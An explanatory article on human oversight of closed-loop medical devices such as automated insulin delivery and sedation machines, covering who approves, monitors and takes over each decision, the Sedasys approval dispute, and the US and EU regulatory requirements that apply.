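# Human-in-the-Loop Safety Assurance for AI-Assisted Control of Medical Devices

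## The control loop and the people in it

Physiologic closed-loop control (PCLC) is the automatic adjustment of a treatment using feedback from a sensor that measures the patient. Insulin pumps do this with a glucose sensor, some ventilators with an oxygen sensor, and some anaesthesia machines with a measurement of exhaled gas or brain activity. A patient or clinician still starts the automatic mode, supplies information that the sensor cannot pick up, and takes over when the automation stops. Human-in-the-loop safety assurance means showing that the machine and the people together are safe enough for the intended use. Developers are now also experimenting with AI components that sit above the automatic control and propose goals, settings or doses.

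### A day on an insulin pump

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the condition have to take insulin for life. Automated insulin delivery (AID) handles part of this task with a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump working in a closed loop.

An adult using an automated insulin delivery system goes to bed wearing a pump and a sensor under the skin. Every five to ten minutes through the night, the algorithm uses the latest glucose reading to raise or lower insulin delivery slightly, without any action from the user. At breakfast the user has to estimate the carbohydrate in the meal and enter the figure, and the pump immediately gives a larger dose. Before an afternoon bike ride, the user switches on an exercise setting so that the pump gives less insulin. In the evening the pump's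 tube comes loose from the skin, and glucose rises however much insulin the algorithm orders, until the user notices and replaces the tube.

In control engineering, the *sensor* measures the quantity under control, here glucose in the tissue fluid. The *controller* is the algorithm that turns readings and targets into commands, and the *actuator*, here the pump, carries them out. The *target* is the value the controller steers towards. One commercial app, CamAPS FX, has a default target of 104 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood), which the user can set anywhere from 80 to 200. A *disturbance* is any outside influence that changes the measured quantity, such as the breakfast or the bike ride.

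Delay makes the problem hard. The sensor reading lags behind the blood, partly because of physiology and partly because of the sensor and its data processing (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, 2016). Insulin infused under the skin then takes hours to finish acting. A controller that used only the latest reading would order insulin when glucose was high. Five minutes later glucose would still be high, because the insulin had barely begun to work, so the controller would order more. A couple of hours later, all those doses would be acting together and glucose would fall much too far.

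Controllers therefore keep track of insulin on board, meaning insulin already delivered that has not yet finished acting, and many also forecast glucose. The Omnipod 5 system uses each reading to predict glucose over the next 60 minutes and bases its next small dose on that prediction. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) sorts the algorithms into three usual families. Model predictive control uses a model of the body to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. Proportional-integral-derivative control responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic applies graded rules like those a clinician might state.

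### One meal in numbers

In this example, an adult has a carbohydrate ratio of 10 g per unit, meaning that one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate. Their correction factor, which many authors call insulin sensitivity, is 50 mg/dL per unit, so one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Their target glucose is 110 mg/dL. These are illustrative round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not dosing advice.

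This adult sits down to a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate, with glucose at 110 mg/dL and no insulin on board, and announces the 60 g to the pump:

- meal dose: 60 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 6 units
- correction: (110 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0 units

The pump gives 6 units. With a starting glucose of 160 mg/dL the correction would be 1 unit and the total 7.

The same two ratios show roughly how large a disturbance the meal is. If one unit covers 10 g and also lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, then 10 g must raise glucose by about 50 mg/dL, and the whole meal by about 300. The estimate is rough because real bodies do not respond so linearly. With no insulin for the meal, glucose would rise from 110 towards 410 mg/dL. If the user instead enters 70 g for the same plate, the pump gives one unit too many, enough to bring glucose down to 60 mg/dL unless the controller cuts its background delivery in time. Clinicians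 count anything below 70 mg/dL as hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose.

### Hybrid and full closed loops

A hybrid closed loop is an AID system that adjusts insulin automatically but still needs the user to announce meals. A full closed loop does not need this. Bally, Thabit and Hovorka (2017) explain in *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* that hybrid systems need the announcement because insulin takes time to act, so a dose that starts only when the sensor shows the meal is already late.

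Software can try to detect meals automatically. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals, many of them tested only on simulated patients. The algorithms detected a median of 88% of meals, and a median of 93% of their detections were real meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. In the example, the body would be absorbing the 60 g of carbohydrate for about half an hour without the 6 units of insulin. But people are unreliable too. Royston and colleagues cite evidence that up to half of adolescents skip or delay their meal doses, so for them the alternative to slow detection may be a late announcement or none.

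The best direct comparison so far comes from the CLOSE-IT trial, which Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fully closed-loop systems*. Adults with type 1 diabetes used AndroidAPS, an open-source system that users set up themselves, and announced their meals for 12 weeks. The investigators then randomly assigned them to another 12 weeks with or without meal announcements. Those who stopped announcing spent 66% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual "time in range", compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points in favour of announcing, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points in favour to 1.7 points against. That difference is small given that users no longer had to announce meals several times a day. However, the results are preliminary and cover only one, unusually configurable algorithm. Average time in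 range is also a poor measure of rare, severe lows.

At the start of 2026, Lal and colleagues knew of no commercial system with regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discussed a first trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults, which suggested that the algorithm may meet glucose targets without announcements. For type 2 diabetes, the 2026 review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial of a fully closed loop in 26 adults who needed dialysis. Time in range was 52.8% on the closed loop and 37.7% on conventional insulin therapy. The only episode of severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

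"Fully closed loop" can mean no meal announcements, no user input of any kind or, to a few people, no human oversight at all. A roadmap from Breakthrough T1D, a type 1 diabetes charity, tried to standardize the definition in October 2026. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the definition excludes systems that require users to announce meals or activity, and grades the rest by results. The lowest class must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than half the time, and the highest for more than 90%, with under 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. Even with a system in the top class, the user would still have work to do, such as noticing a failed infusion site.

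### The operator and the body

A person can have two roles in a control loop. As the operator, they choose the target, announce meals and answer alarms. They can also be the thing under control, which engineers call the *plant*. *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta, 2025) makes the same distinction between people who give the controller its inputs and people who disturb the plant. It notes that traditional methods for designing provably safe controllers treat human inputs as random external disturbances. This is a poor model of someone entering what they ate for lunch, because the input is deliberate and depends on the meal.

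In home insulin delivery the operator and the plant are usually the same person, and what that person does can enter the loop by both routes. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, give the case of someone who takes the prescribed dose for a meal and then exercises hard straight afterwards. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If it made the 6 units in the example act just one fifth more strongly, the surplus would be worth 1.2 units, or 60 mg/dL, and glucose would head for 50. The user entered the right number and the pump did the right sum. There is a further difficulty, which is that low glucose clouds thinking, so the operator may be least capable at the moment when the body most needs help. (A small child on a pump is a different case, since a parent operates it and has to guess how the child feels.)

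In anaesthesia, the roles of patient and operator are completely separate. The patient is unconscious, and an anaesthetist watches the monitors. The patient's blood chemistry does not affect the anaesthetist's judgement, but the anaesthetist cannot feel what the patient feels and has to rely on the instruments.

### Other loops in the hospital

Closed-loop anaesthesia has two main forms. A gas machine can measure the anaesthetic in the last part of each exhaled breath and adjust how much the patient inhales. An infusion system can measure the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and adjust the flow of an intravenous drug. In both forms, the drug affects more than the quantity being measured. For example, anaesthetics also lower blood pressure, which a loop that measures only the EEG cannot detect.

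Automatic oxygen control usually starts from a pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The ventilator, or a simpler oxygen device, then adjusts the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes. Some ventilators can also adjust the pressure they keep in the lungs at the end of each breath, and some respond to exhaled carbon dioxide. Movement can distort the oximeter reading, so a sudden drop may mean a real emergency or only that the patient has moved a hand.

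A blood-pressure controller measures the patient's pressure and adjusts an infusion of fluid or of a drug that acts on the heart and blood vessels. Disturbances include turning the patient over and any other treatment that changes the pressure. If an anaesthesia controller is running on the same patient, the two controllers disturb each other through their effects on the body. For example, more anaesthetic lowers the pressure, and the blood-pressure controller responds to the fall.

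The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists these examples in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The FDA is a *regulator*, a public authority that decides whether a manufacturer may sell a medical device. A *guidance document*, such as *Technical Considerations*, gives a regulator's current thinking and nonbinding recommendations. A *premarket submission* is the file of evidence that a manufacturer sends to the regulator before selling a device. A *standard* is a technical document in which an expert body sets out an agreed way of doing something. The most important one here is ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices.

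### A slower layer on top

All the loops so far have two layers: a person who sets up the loop and a controller that runs it. An AI planner adds a third layer above the controller. It proposes goals, settings, doses or sequences of steps but doesn't run the fast feedback loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of engineering control in general, describes the usual arrangement when the planner is a language model. The planner updates targets and limits from time to time, and the controller keeps using the last values it received until new ones arrive.

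In the insulin example, the controller acts every few minutes. A planner might review two weeks of readings, find that glucose runs high after most meals, and propose a carbohydrate ratio of 9 g per unit instead of 10. The planner sends no command to the pump, but if the change goes through, the dose for the 60 g meal rises from 6 units to about 6.7, and it stays at that level for every later meal of that size until somebody changes the ratio back.

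Controllers differ in whether they use machine learning. Several commercial insulin algorithms already adapt to their users, while Tandem's Control-IQ uses preprogrammed settings and does not learn, according to Royston and colleagues. Isaacs reports that neural-network systems for insulin delivery have reached phase 3 trials. With or without machine learning, these algorithms all act as controllers, turning glucose readings into pump commands.

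The same applies to a language model used as the controller. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) trains a model to choose the insulin dose directly from recent glucose readings and insulin on board, with fixed safety rules checking each dose before the pump acts. In ten simulated adults, the better version kept glucose in range 73.5% of the time without meal announcements, compared with 69.8% for a conventional baseline that received meal information. However, it also had a higher rate of catastrophic failures, defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, at 1.6% compared with 0.35%. Although the model produces fluent explanations, it is a controller, and its mistakes reach the safety rules within minutes, whereas a planner's mistake can stay in the settings for weeks and look like an ordinary ratio.

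## Assigning each decision to a person or a machine

Someone will catch a wrong carbohydrate ratio early only if checking it is their job. To avoid leaving decisions unassigned, a design team can go through the decisions in a treatment one at a time and assign each one to a person or a machine before designing any screens or alarms.

The team lists every decision in the treatment, from switching the device on to switching it off, including rare decisions, such as what to do about a failed tube, and decisions that look like mere settings, such as the target. For each one, it records who sets the goal, who proposes an action, who approves it, who acts, who monitors the result and who takes over if it goes wrong. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers work out much of this: whether doctors, nurses, patients or other caregivers will operate the device, whether patients can change the target,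 how much clinical supervision to expect, and whether the automation will choose any therapeutic goals itself.

Here is one reasonable allocation for the adult in the insulin example. Another clinic might divide the work differently.

| Decision | Patient | Clinician | Controller | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose target of 110 mg/dL | Approves; acts by entering it | Sets the goal; proposes; monitors at visits; takes over if lows become frequent | None | None |
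| Change of carbohydrate ratio from 10 to 9 g per unit | Acts by entering it; takes over by restoring 10 | Sets the goal; approves or refuses; monitors the next two weeks | None | Proposes |
| Dose for a 60 g meal | Approves; monitors; takes over | Sets the goal, through the target and ratio | Proposes 6 units; acts | None |
| Background insulin, every few minutes | Approves in advance by switching on automatic mode; monitors through alarms; takes over | Sets the goal, through the target | Proposes; acts | None |
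| Exercise setting for a bike ride | Sets the goal; proposes; approves; monitors; takes over | None | Acts by giving less insulin | None |
| Loose tube | Approves a change of tube; acts; monitors; takes over with an injection pen | Sets the goal, in a written plan | Proposes a check by sounding an alarm | None |

Each job appears only once in each row, because two people who share monitoring can each assume that the other is doing it.

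The planner has only one entry, but it matters. If the clinician approves 9 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin when the correct ratio is 10, the extra insulin at each 60 g meal lowers glucose by about 33 mg/dL, from 110 to 77, leaving little margin for the further drop a bike ride could cause.

At night, the allocation in the background insulin row works only if the alarm wakes the person responsible for monitoring and taking over.

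A user can also influence a decision without making it. The CamAPS FX insulin app has a "Boost" setting, which raises automatic delivery by about 35% and turns itself off once glucose reaches the target. The user says that more insulin is needed, but the controller still chooses the doses. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) compared days with and without Boost in 76 people. Time below 70 mg/dL was almost the same, at 3.2% and 3.3%. But people seem to have used Boost mostly when their glucose was unusually high, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened on those days without it.

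### Levels of automation

Engineers often summarise the division of work as a level of automation. For medical equipment, the main reference is the technical report TR 60601-4-1. The IEC (2017), an international standards body for electrical equipment, wrote it to help manufacturers with risk management and usability. It is guidance, not a requirement, and BSI, the British standards body, classes it as "informative" in *Medical electrical equipment*.

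*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the IEC report describes autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. These correspond roughly to proposing, approving, acting and monitoring in the table above. Setting the goal and taking over have no direct counterpart among the four.

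Surgical robots usually get a single number for autonomy instead. Nagy and Haidegger's scale has six levels: 0 (no autonomy), 1 (robot assistance), 2 (task-level autonomy), 3 (supervised autonomy), 4 (high-level autonomy) and 5 (full autonomy). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar scale to 49 robots. It put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously, and four at level 2, where the robot can carry out a preprogrammed task. The other three reached level 3, the highest level assigned, because they could generate a plan for the individual patient.

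A single level works badly for a machine that is highly automatic in one function and manual in another. The four functions are easy to assign for TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip surgery. Its software generates a plan for the patient's anatomy, the surgeon reviews and selects the plan, the robot executes it by milling the bone, and the surgeon monitors the milling. But Lee and colleagues put this robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts this kind of robotic bone milling at level 4. This is probably because Lee and colleagues graded the robot as a whole and *Surgery 4.0* graded only the cutting. *Surgery 4.0* also gives level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye before the laser cuts by itself.

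The insulin system has the same problem. Any single level of automation will be too low for the night, when the controller works alone, or too high for breakfast, when it needs the patient's input.

A higher level of autonomy also doesn't mean a higher risk. One of the three level 3 robots extracts hair follicles for transplants, whereas surgeons use level 1 robots to remove cancerous prostates. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure, and the FDA's risk framework for devices that use language models has two axes. Levels are still useful shorthand for describing a single function, but they can't replace the table.

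### Approval, supervision and review

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each action before the machine carries it out, supervises the machine as it acts by itself and can intervene, or reviews the record afterwards. In each case, the person needs enough time, the right information and real authority, but a device can easily have nominal oversight without providing these.

Approval before each action suits the change to the carbohydrate ratio, because the clinician can safely take three days to decide. The clinician needs to see the old ratio, the proposed one and the readings behind the proposal, and may also need to question the patient. For example, if glucose runs high after meals because the patient doses 20 minutes after starting to eat, a stronger ratio is the wrong remedy, and the glucose readings alone may not reveal this. The clinician must be able to refuse the change,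 and the pump must keep the old ratio until they answer.

The same arrangement would be impractical for background insulin. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in eight hours of sleep. Nobody could approve them all, and a patient who tried would soon be approving them without looking.

Supervision depends on a race against the clock. The time left for a person to act is:

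time to harm − time to detect the problem − time for the remedy to work

When an insulin pump gives one unit too many, the harm usually develops slowly enough for an awake patient to notice and eat some sugar. A fall in blood pressure during surgery can leave much less time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's mean pressure is 75 mmHg and falling by 5 mmHg every minute, and the anaesthetist wants to keep it above 65 mmHg. At that rate, it will reach the limit in two minutes. The remedy is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

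Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, give 10 to 30 seconds for the response of an automatic loop with a sensor inside an artery. An injection of phenylephrine, a common vasopressor, takes another 1 to 3 minutes to work. (They describe the 10 to 30 seconds as including the drug's effect, which is hard to square with their own figures for the drugs, so this example treats it as the time to a new dose.) If the loop takes 30 seconds and the drug works as fast as it can, the sum is:

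120 s − 30 s − 60 s = 30 s

So if the controller has to ask permission, the anaesthetist has 30 seconds to check that the reading is genuine and confirm the dose. Felippe and colleagues report that in manual care clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure. An on-screen prompt would probably speed them up, but relying on an answer within 30 seconds would be unwise. If the drug takes three minutes to work, the time left is minus 90 seconds, and even a controller acting alone would be too late unless it had started before the pressure fell.

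It is better here for the anaesthetist to approve a target and a maximum dose before the operation, and for the controller to then act within them under supervision. The anaesthetist still needs a display that shows what the controller is doing, a way to stop it, and enough time free from other tasks to use both. Felippe and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance who monitors the loop, what triggers a manual takeover and how staff record it.

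Reviewing an action afterwards can't undo it, so later review is suitable as the only oversight when a single mistake does little harm. For example, a clinician who looks through two weeks of insulin records can spot an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio that is slightly too strong. The clinician needs time set aside to read the records, the authority to change the settings, and a complete record that includes the times when the patient overrode the system.

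### Handing over control

Before automatic control starts, the device needs certain information about the patient, itself and the surroundings, which the FDA calls the *entrance criteria*. The user may enter this information, another device may send it, or the device may already have it. For an insulin pump, the criteria would include a working sensor, the target, the two ratios and the insulin on board.

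A missing item can be dangerous. Suppose the adult in the example has used an injection pen, and 1 unit of that insulin has yet to act. Their glucose is 210 mg/dL when they switch on automatic mode. If the controller starts with insulin on board set to zero, it calculates a correction of (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2 units. Together with the injected unit, that makes 3 units, enough to lower glucose to 60 mg/dL. If the device had prompted the user to enter recent injections, the controller would have ordered 1 unit and glucose would have settled at 110 mg/dL.

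The *exit criteria* are what the device must tell the user when automatic control ends, such as the state of the patient, the state of the device and how much drug it has delivered. If a glucose sensor fails, the patient can measure their glucose with a finger-prick test. But they also need to know whether the pump is still delivering insulin and how much insulin is still active in their body, or they could make the same mistake as the controller. The FDA recommends that the display always make clear which mode the device is in and when it changes, since a user who wrongly believes that the automatic mode is running has no reason to act.

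An alarm only starts the handover to a person, who must then notice it, understand the situation and take the controls. Nagy and Haidegger point out that, from level 3 up, a surgical robot must recognise unexpected events by itself and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. The robot's reaction time then becomes critical, and it must act safely until the surgeon responds. Experiments can show how quickly people respond after a long uneventful period.

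The design team has to decide whether the machine may resume automatic control by itself or must wait for a person. Sedasys, a sedation machine, did both, depending on the alarm.

### The Sedasys dispute

Sedasys was a machine that gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to healthy or mildly ill adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing. The drug's US label said that only people trained in general anaesthesia and not involved in the procedure should give it for this kind of sedation. Gastroenterologists had petitioned the FDA to remove this restriction, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists testified at the hearing, according to the society's *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The restriction was still on the label in 2013. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, tried another approach with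 Sedasys, which would monitor the patient and help a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how work was divided between the clinical team and the machine. The team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose and ran the pump. It measured oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested responsiveness by asking the patient to squeeze a handset. When blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the sedative and later restarted it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the sedative until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure only set off an alarm, because the sedative might not be the cause.

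Only people could increase the dose. They could also press a button to give a small extra dose. Even an alarm for stopped breathing triggered a warning without blocking the button. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies.

That trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave under a gastroenterologist's direction. During colonoscopy, blood oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of Sedasys patients and 15% of the others. Sedasys patients also woke faster. In upper endoscopy, the difference in the main oxygen measure was not statistically significant. However, 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. Chance could explain the difference between such small numbers, but a patient who becomes deeply sedated may need an anaesthesiologist.

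In 2009, an advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval of Sedasys with conditions. One condition, backed unanimously, was that one team member should only monitor the device and manage the patient's airway. But the FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010. It argued that the cases of deep sedation did not support letting more kinds of clinician give propofol, and that nobody had tested the proposed training in a clinical study. The anaesthesiologists' society supported the rejection. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review.

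The company replied that an anaesthesiologist usually isn't involved in these procedures, as *FDA Rejects J&J Anesthesia System* in Drug Discovery and Development reports. It also complained that the FDA was now asking for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group, which it had never raised before the rejection, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review.

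Both sides had a point because they were comparing Sedasys with different alternatives. The company had good evidence that, during colonoscopy, nurses using Sedasys maintained patients' oxygen levels better than nurses using the older drugs. But it had not shown that a nurse using Sedasys was as safe as an anaesthesiologist giving propofol, the standard on propofol's label.

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 after the company added a training programme from an independent group. The agency required a dedicated person to manage the sedation and allowed the machine only where an anaesthesia professional was "immediately available", meaning on site and able to respond to an emergency. Two further studies could have led the FDA to lift the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would have kept the requirement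 in place. The other, with 7,430 patients, was to show that no more than one patient in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional.

In *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses, a former president of the anaesthesiologists' society said it was unclear whether "immediately available" meant in the room, in the institution or within a few minutes. The difference matters a great deal for a patient who has stopped breathing.

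Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys. It denied that safety was the reason, and a gastroenterologist at a hospital that had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures said the company had described the decision as purely economic. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes the withdrawal to the design instead: the machine could lower the dose but not raise it, worked too slowly for busy endoscopy units, and had approval only for moderate sedation.

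The payment rules probably hurt Sedasys too. AORN explains that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case and an anaesthesia provider $600 to $2,000, but the provider could bill separately, while the facility had to cover Sedasys from its fixed payment. A clinic could not use the machine without an anaesthesia professional on site, and a hospital with such a professional could often save money by having them give the propofol instead.

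## The rules and standards that apply

The FDA approved Sedasys on the condition that it be used only where an anaesthesia professional was on site, so the company had to comply. Most of what regulators publish about closed-loop devices is less binding. The wording usually shows whether a provision is binding. Statutes, regulations and conditions of approval use "must" or "shall", while FDA guidance documents use "should" for recommendations. A manufacturer does not have to follow a recommendation if it meets the legal requirement another way, but the FDA's reviewers will probably ask why.

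Standards are also voluntary unless a law makes one compulsory.

### Finding the US requirements

A developer first has to determine whether the product is legally a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded some software from the definition, including certain programs that make recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them.

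An AI planner that proposes a new carbohydrate ratio to a clinician probably still counts as a medical device, because the exclusion for clinical decision support software doesn't cover software that analyses patterns or signals from a measuring system, such as a continuous glucose sensor. The FDA already has a regulation for "insulin therapy adjustment devices" (21 CFR 862.1358), which use sensor data to recommend changes in insulin treatment. One condition is that the manufacturer must not intend the device for automated insulin dosing. A planner that proposes 9 g per unit and waits for the clinician could therefore fit this category, but it probably couldn't if it changed the pump's ratio by itself.

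The next step is to find the device's class. Class I is for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. The FDA's public classification database gives the class of each existing type of device, along with its regulation number and usual route to market. For the devices discussed here, there are three main routes:

- *510(k) notification.* The manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, comparing intended use, technology and test results. Most Class II devices that need review take this route.
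- *De Novo request.* This is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and nothing suitable to compare it with. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new classification, and later devices of the same type can use the 510(k) route.
- *Premarket approval (PMA).* This is the usual route for Class III. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective on its own evidence, which normally includes clinical studies.

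Insulin systems have gone through PMA, De Novo and 510(k) review. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed loop on the US market, went through PMA in 2016, Tandem's Control-IQ through De Novo in 2019, and Omnipod 5 through 510(k) in 2022. The route changed because the FDA had decided that it understood the risks of these controllers well enough to write general rules for them, although insulin itself was no less dangerous. Sedasys, which had no such rules to follow, needed a PMA.

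Some requirements apply whatever the route. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality system rule (21 CFR part 820) has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The standard is normally voluntary, but this makes it binding in the United States. Among other things, a manufacturer must plan, review, verify and validate its designs and document how it manages risk. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so a company with a sound quality system should not have to rebuild it. However, older documents can contain outdated references. For example, the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices still cites section 820.30 for design controls, and the agency has added a note telling manufacturers to check the current rule.

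An insulin controller that runs on a phone will usually also count as a "cyber device", because it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. By statute, its manufacturer must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after release. The FDA's detailed guidance on how to do this, finalised in February 2026, is not binding.

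### Special controls for insulin controllers

The FDA's Control-IQ decision created a device type called the "interoperable automated glycemic controller" (21 CFR 862.1356). "Interoperable" means that the controller can work with separately authorised sensors and pumps, including those from other companies. The FDA placed the type in Class II and attached *special controls*, which are binding requirements for every device of that type.

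The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions of use, and must collect more data after release if the FDA considers it necessary. A human factors study must show that intended users can operate the device safely. The manufacturer must also trace each hazard to a control and show that the control works in the final design.

Other special controls concern the connections between devices. The controller may take readings only from a sensor cleared under the regulation for integrated glucose monitors (862.1355), and may command only a pump cleared for use with outside controllers (880.5730), unless the FDA accepts an alternative. It must keep treatment safe when a connection drops or returns. It must also log its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and the user's responses to them.

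In the meal example, suppose the controller orders 6 units, the pump delivers them, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. A badly designed controller might send the order again, and the patient would receive 12 units for a meal that needed 6. The extra insulin would be enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL, so a patient starting at 110 would lose consciousness long before using all of it.

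The manufacturer must also have a training plan for users and clinicians, and must agree with the makers of the connected devices on who handles complaints and reports injuries. Without such an agreement, the makers of the sensor, pump and algorithm could each blame another's product.

These duties are binding, but many leave the required level of performance to the FDA's judgement. The regulation for controllers gives no minimum time in range and no maximum rate of severe lows. The regulation for sensors does set numbers. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value. To find out what clinical results the FDA has accepted for a controller, an assessor has to look at the agency's published decisions on earlier devices.

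### The FDA's guidance on closed loops

The FDA's *Technical Considerations* is the main US document on closed-loop devices in general. The agency published a draft in December 2021 and the final version on 29 September 2023. The final version gives the agency's settled advice but is not binding.

The FDA guidance applies to closed-loop systems in general, from insulin pumps to systems that control body temperature. Parts of it may also apply to pacemakers and other active implants, but the FDA warns that implants can raise further issues, such as the effects of long-term use. The recommendations are for 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions, and for humanitarian exemptions for devices that treat rare conditions. They do not determine a device's class or replace guidance on particular types of device.

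The FDA's final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control includes changes that manufacturers requested. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the FDA added temperature-control systems to the examples at the request of the device company BD. The agency also added calibration drift to the list of sensor risks at GE's request and sensor failure at Medtronic's.

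The longest part of the guidance is about design. It covers hazards from the patient, the device and the user, and then the algorithm, sensor, actuator, safety features and user interface. Shorter parts cover testing in animals and on computer models, human factors testing, and labelling. Manufacturers don't have to address every point, but the FDA wants them to explain in the submission which ones apply to their device.

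The FDA states near the beginning of the guidance that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their plans through a Q-Submission, a formal way to get the agency's feedback before applying. But eleven pages later, it recommends that they describe the model's architecture, its implementation parameters and how they trained it. It also recommends that they explain where the data came from, how they divided it between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device.

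These passages are compatible because the FDA can ask what a manufacturer built without specifying what would be good enough. For example, a company that trained an insulin controller only on adults would have to disclose this and explain why it should work for a ten-year-old. But the guidance does not specify how many children's records would be enough, or how to test a controller that keeps learning after release. The company can ask the FDA about both in a Q-Submission.

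### The draft guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA published more detailed draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers the device's whole life, including risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, the user interface and monitoring after release. Draft guidance has even less standing than final guidance because the FDA issues it for comment and may still change it.

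The guidance has been a draft for a long time. NSF's *FDA's roadmap for guidance documents 2026* shows it on the FDA's fiscal 2026 "B-list", which covers documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it was still unfinished on 2 October 2026 but that the FDA had made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Developers can reasonably use the draft to anticipate the FDA's questions, but they should not cite it as a requirement.

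The other top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalizing the FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots and issuing a first draft on generative AI, on which the FDA (2026) requested public comment in August. Final guidance on pulse oximeters is in the second tier. That guidance matters for automatic oxygen control because a controller that relies on misleading oximeter readings will give the wrong amount of oxygen, however good its algorithm is.

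### Class III in Europe

In the European Union, the main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which is binding in every member state. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

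Rule 22 in Annex VIII of the MDR puts active therapeutic devices, including closed-loop systems, in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines" how the device manages the patient. A closed-loop insulin system clearly fits, because the pump gives the treatment and the sensor reading largely determines the dose. A hybrid closed loop probably fits, since it sets the dose by itself for most of the day and all night.

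The same insulin system can therefore be Class II in the United States and class III in Europe. The requirements differ less than the class numbers suggest, because the US special controls also require clinical data. But in Europe a notified body has to examine the technical file of each class III device, and the manufacturer generally has to conduct a clinical investigation unless an exception applies.

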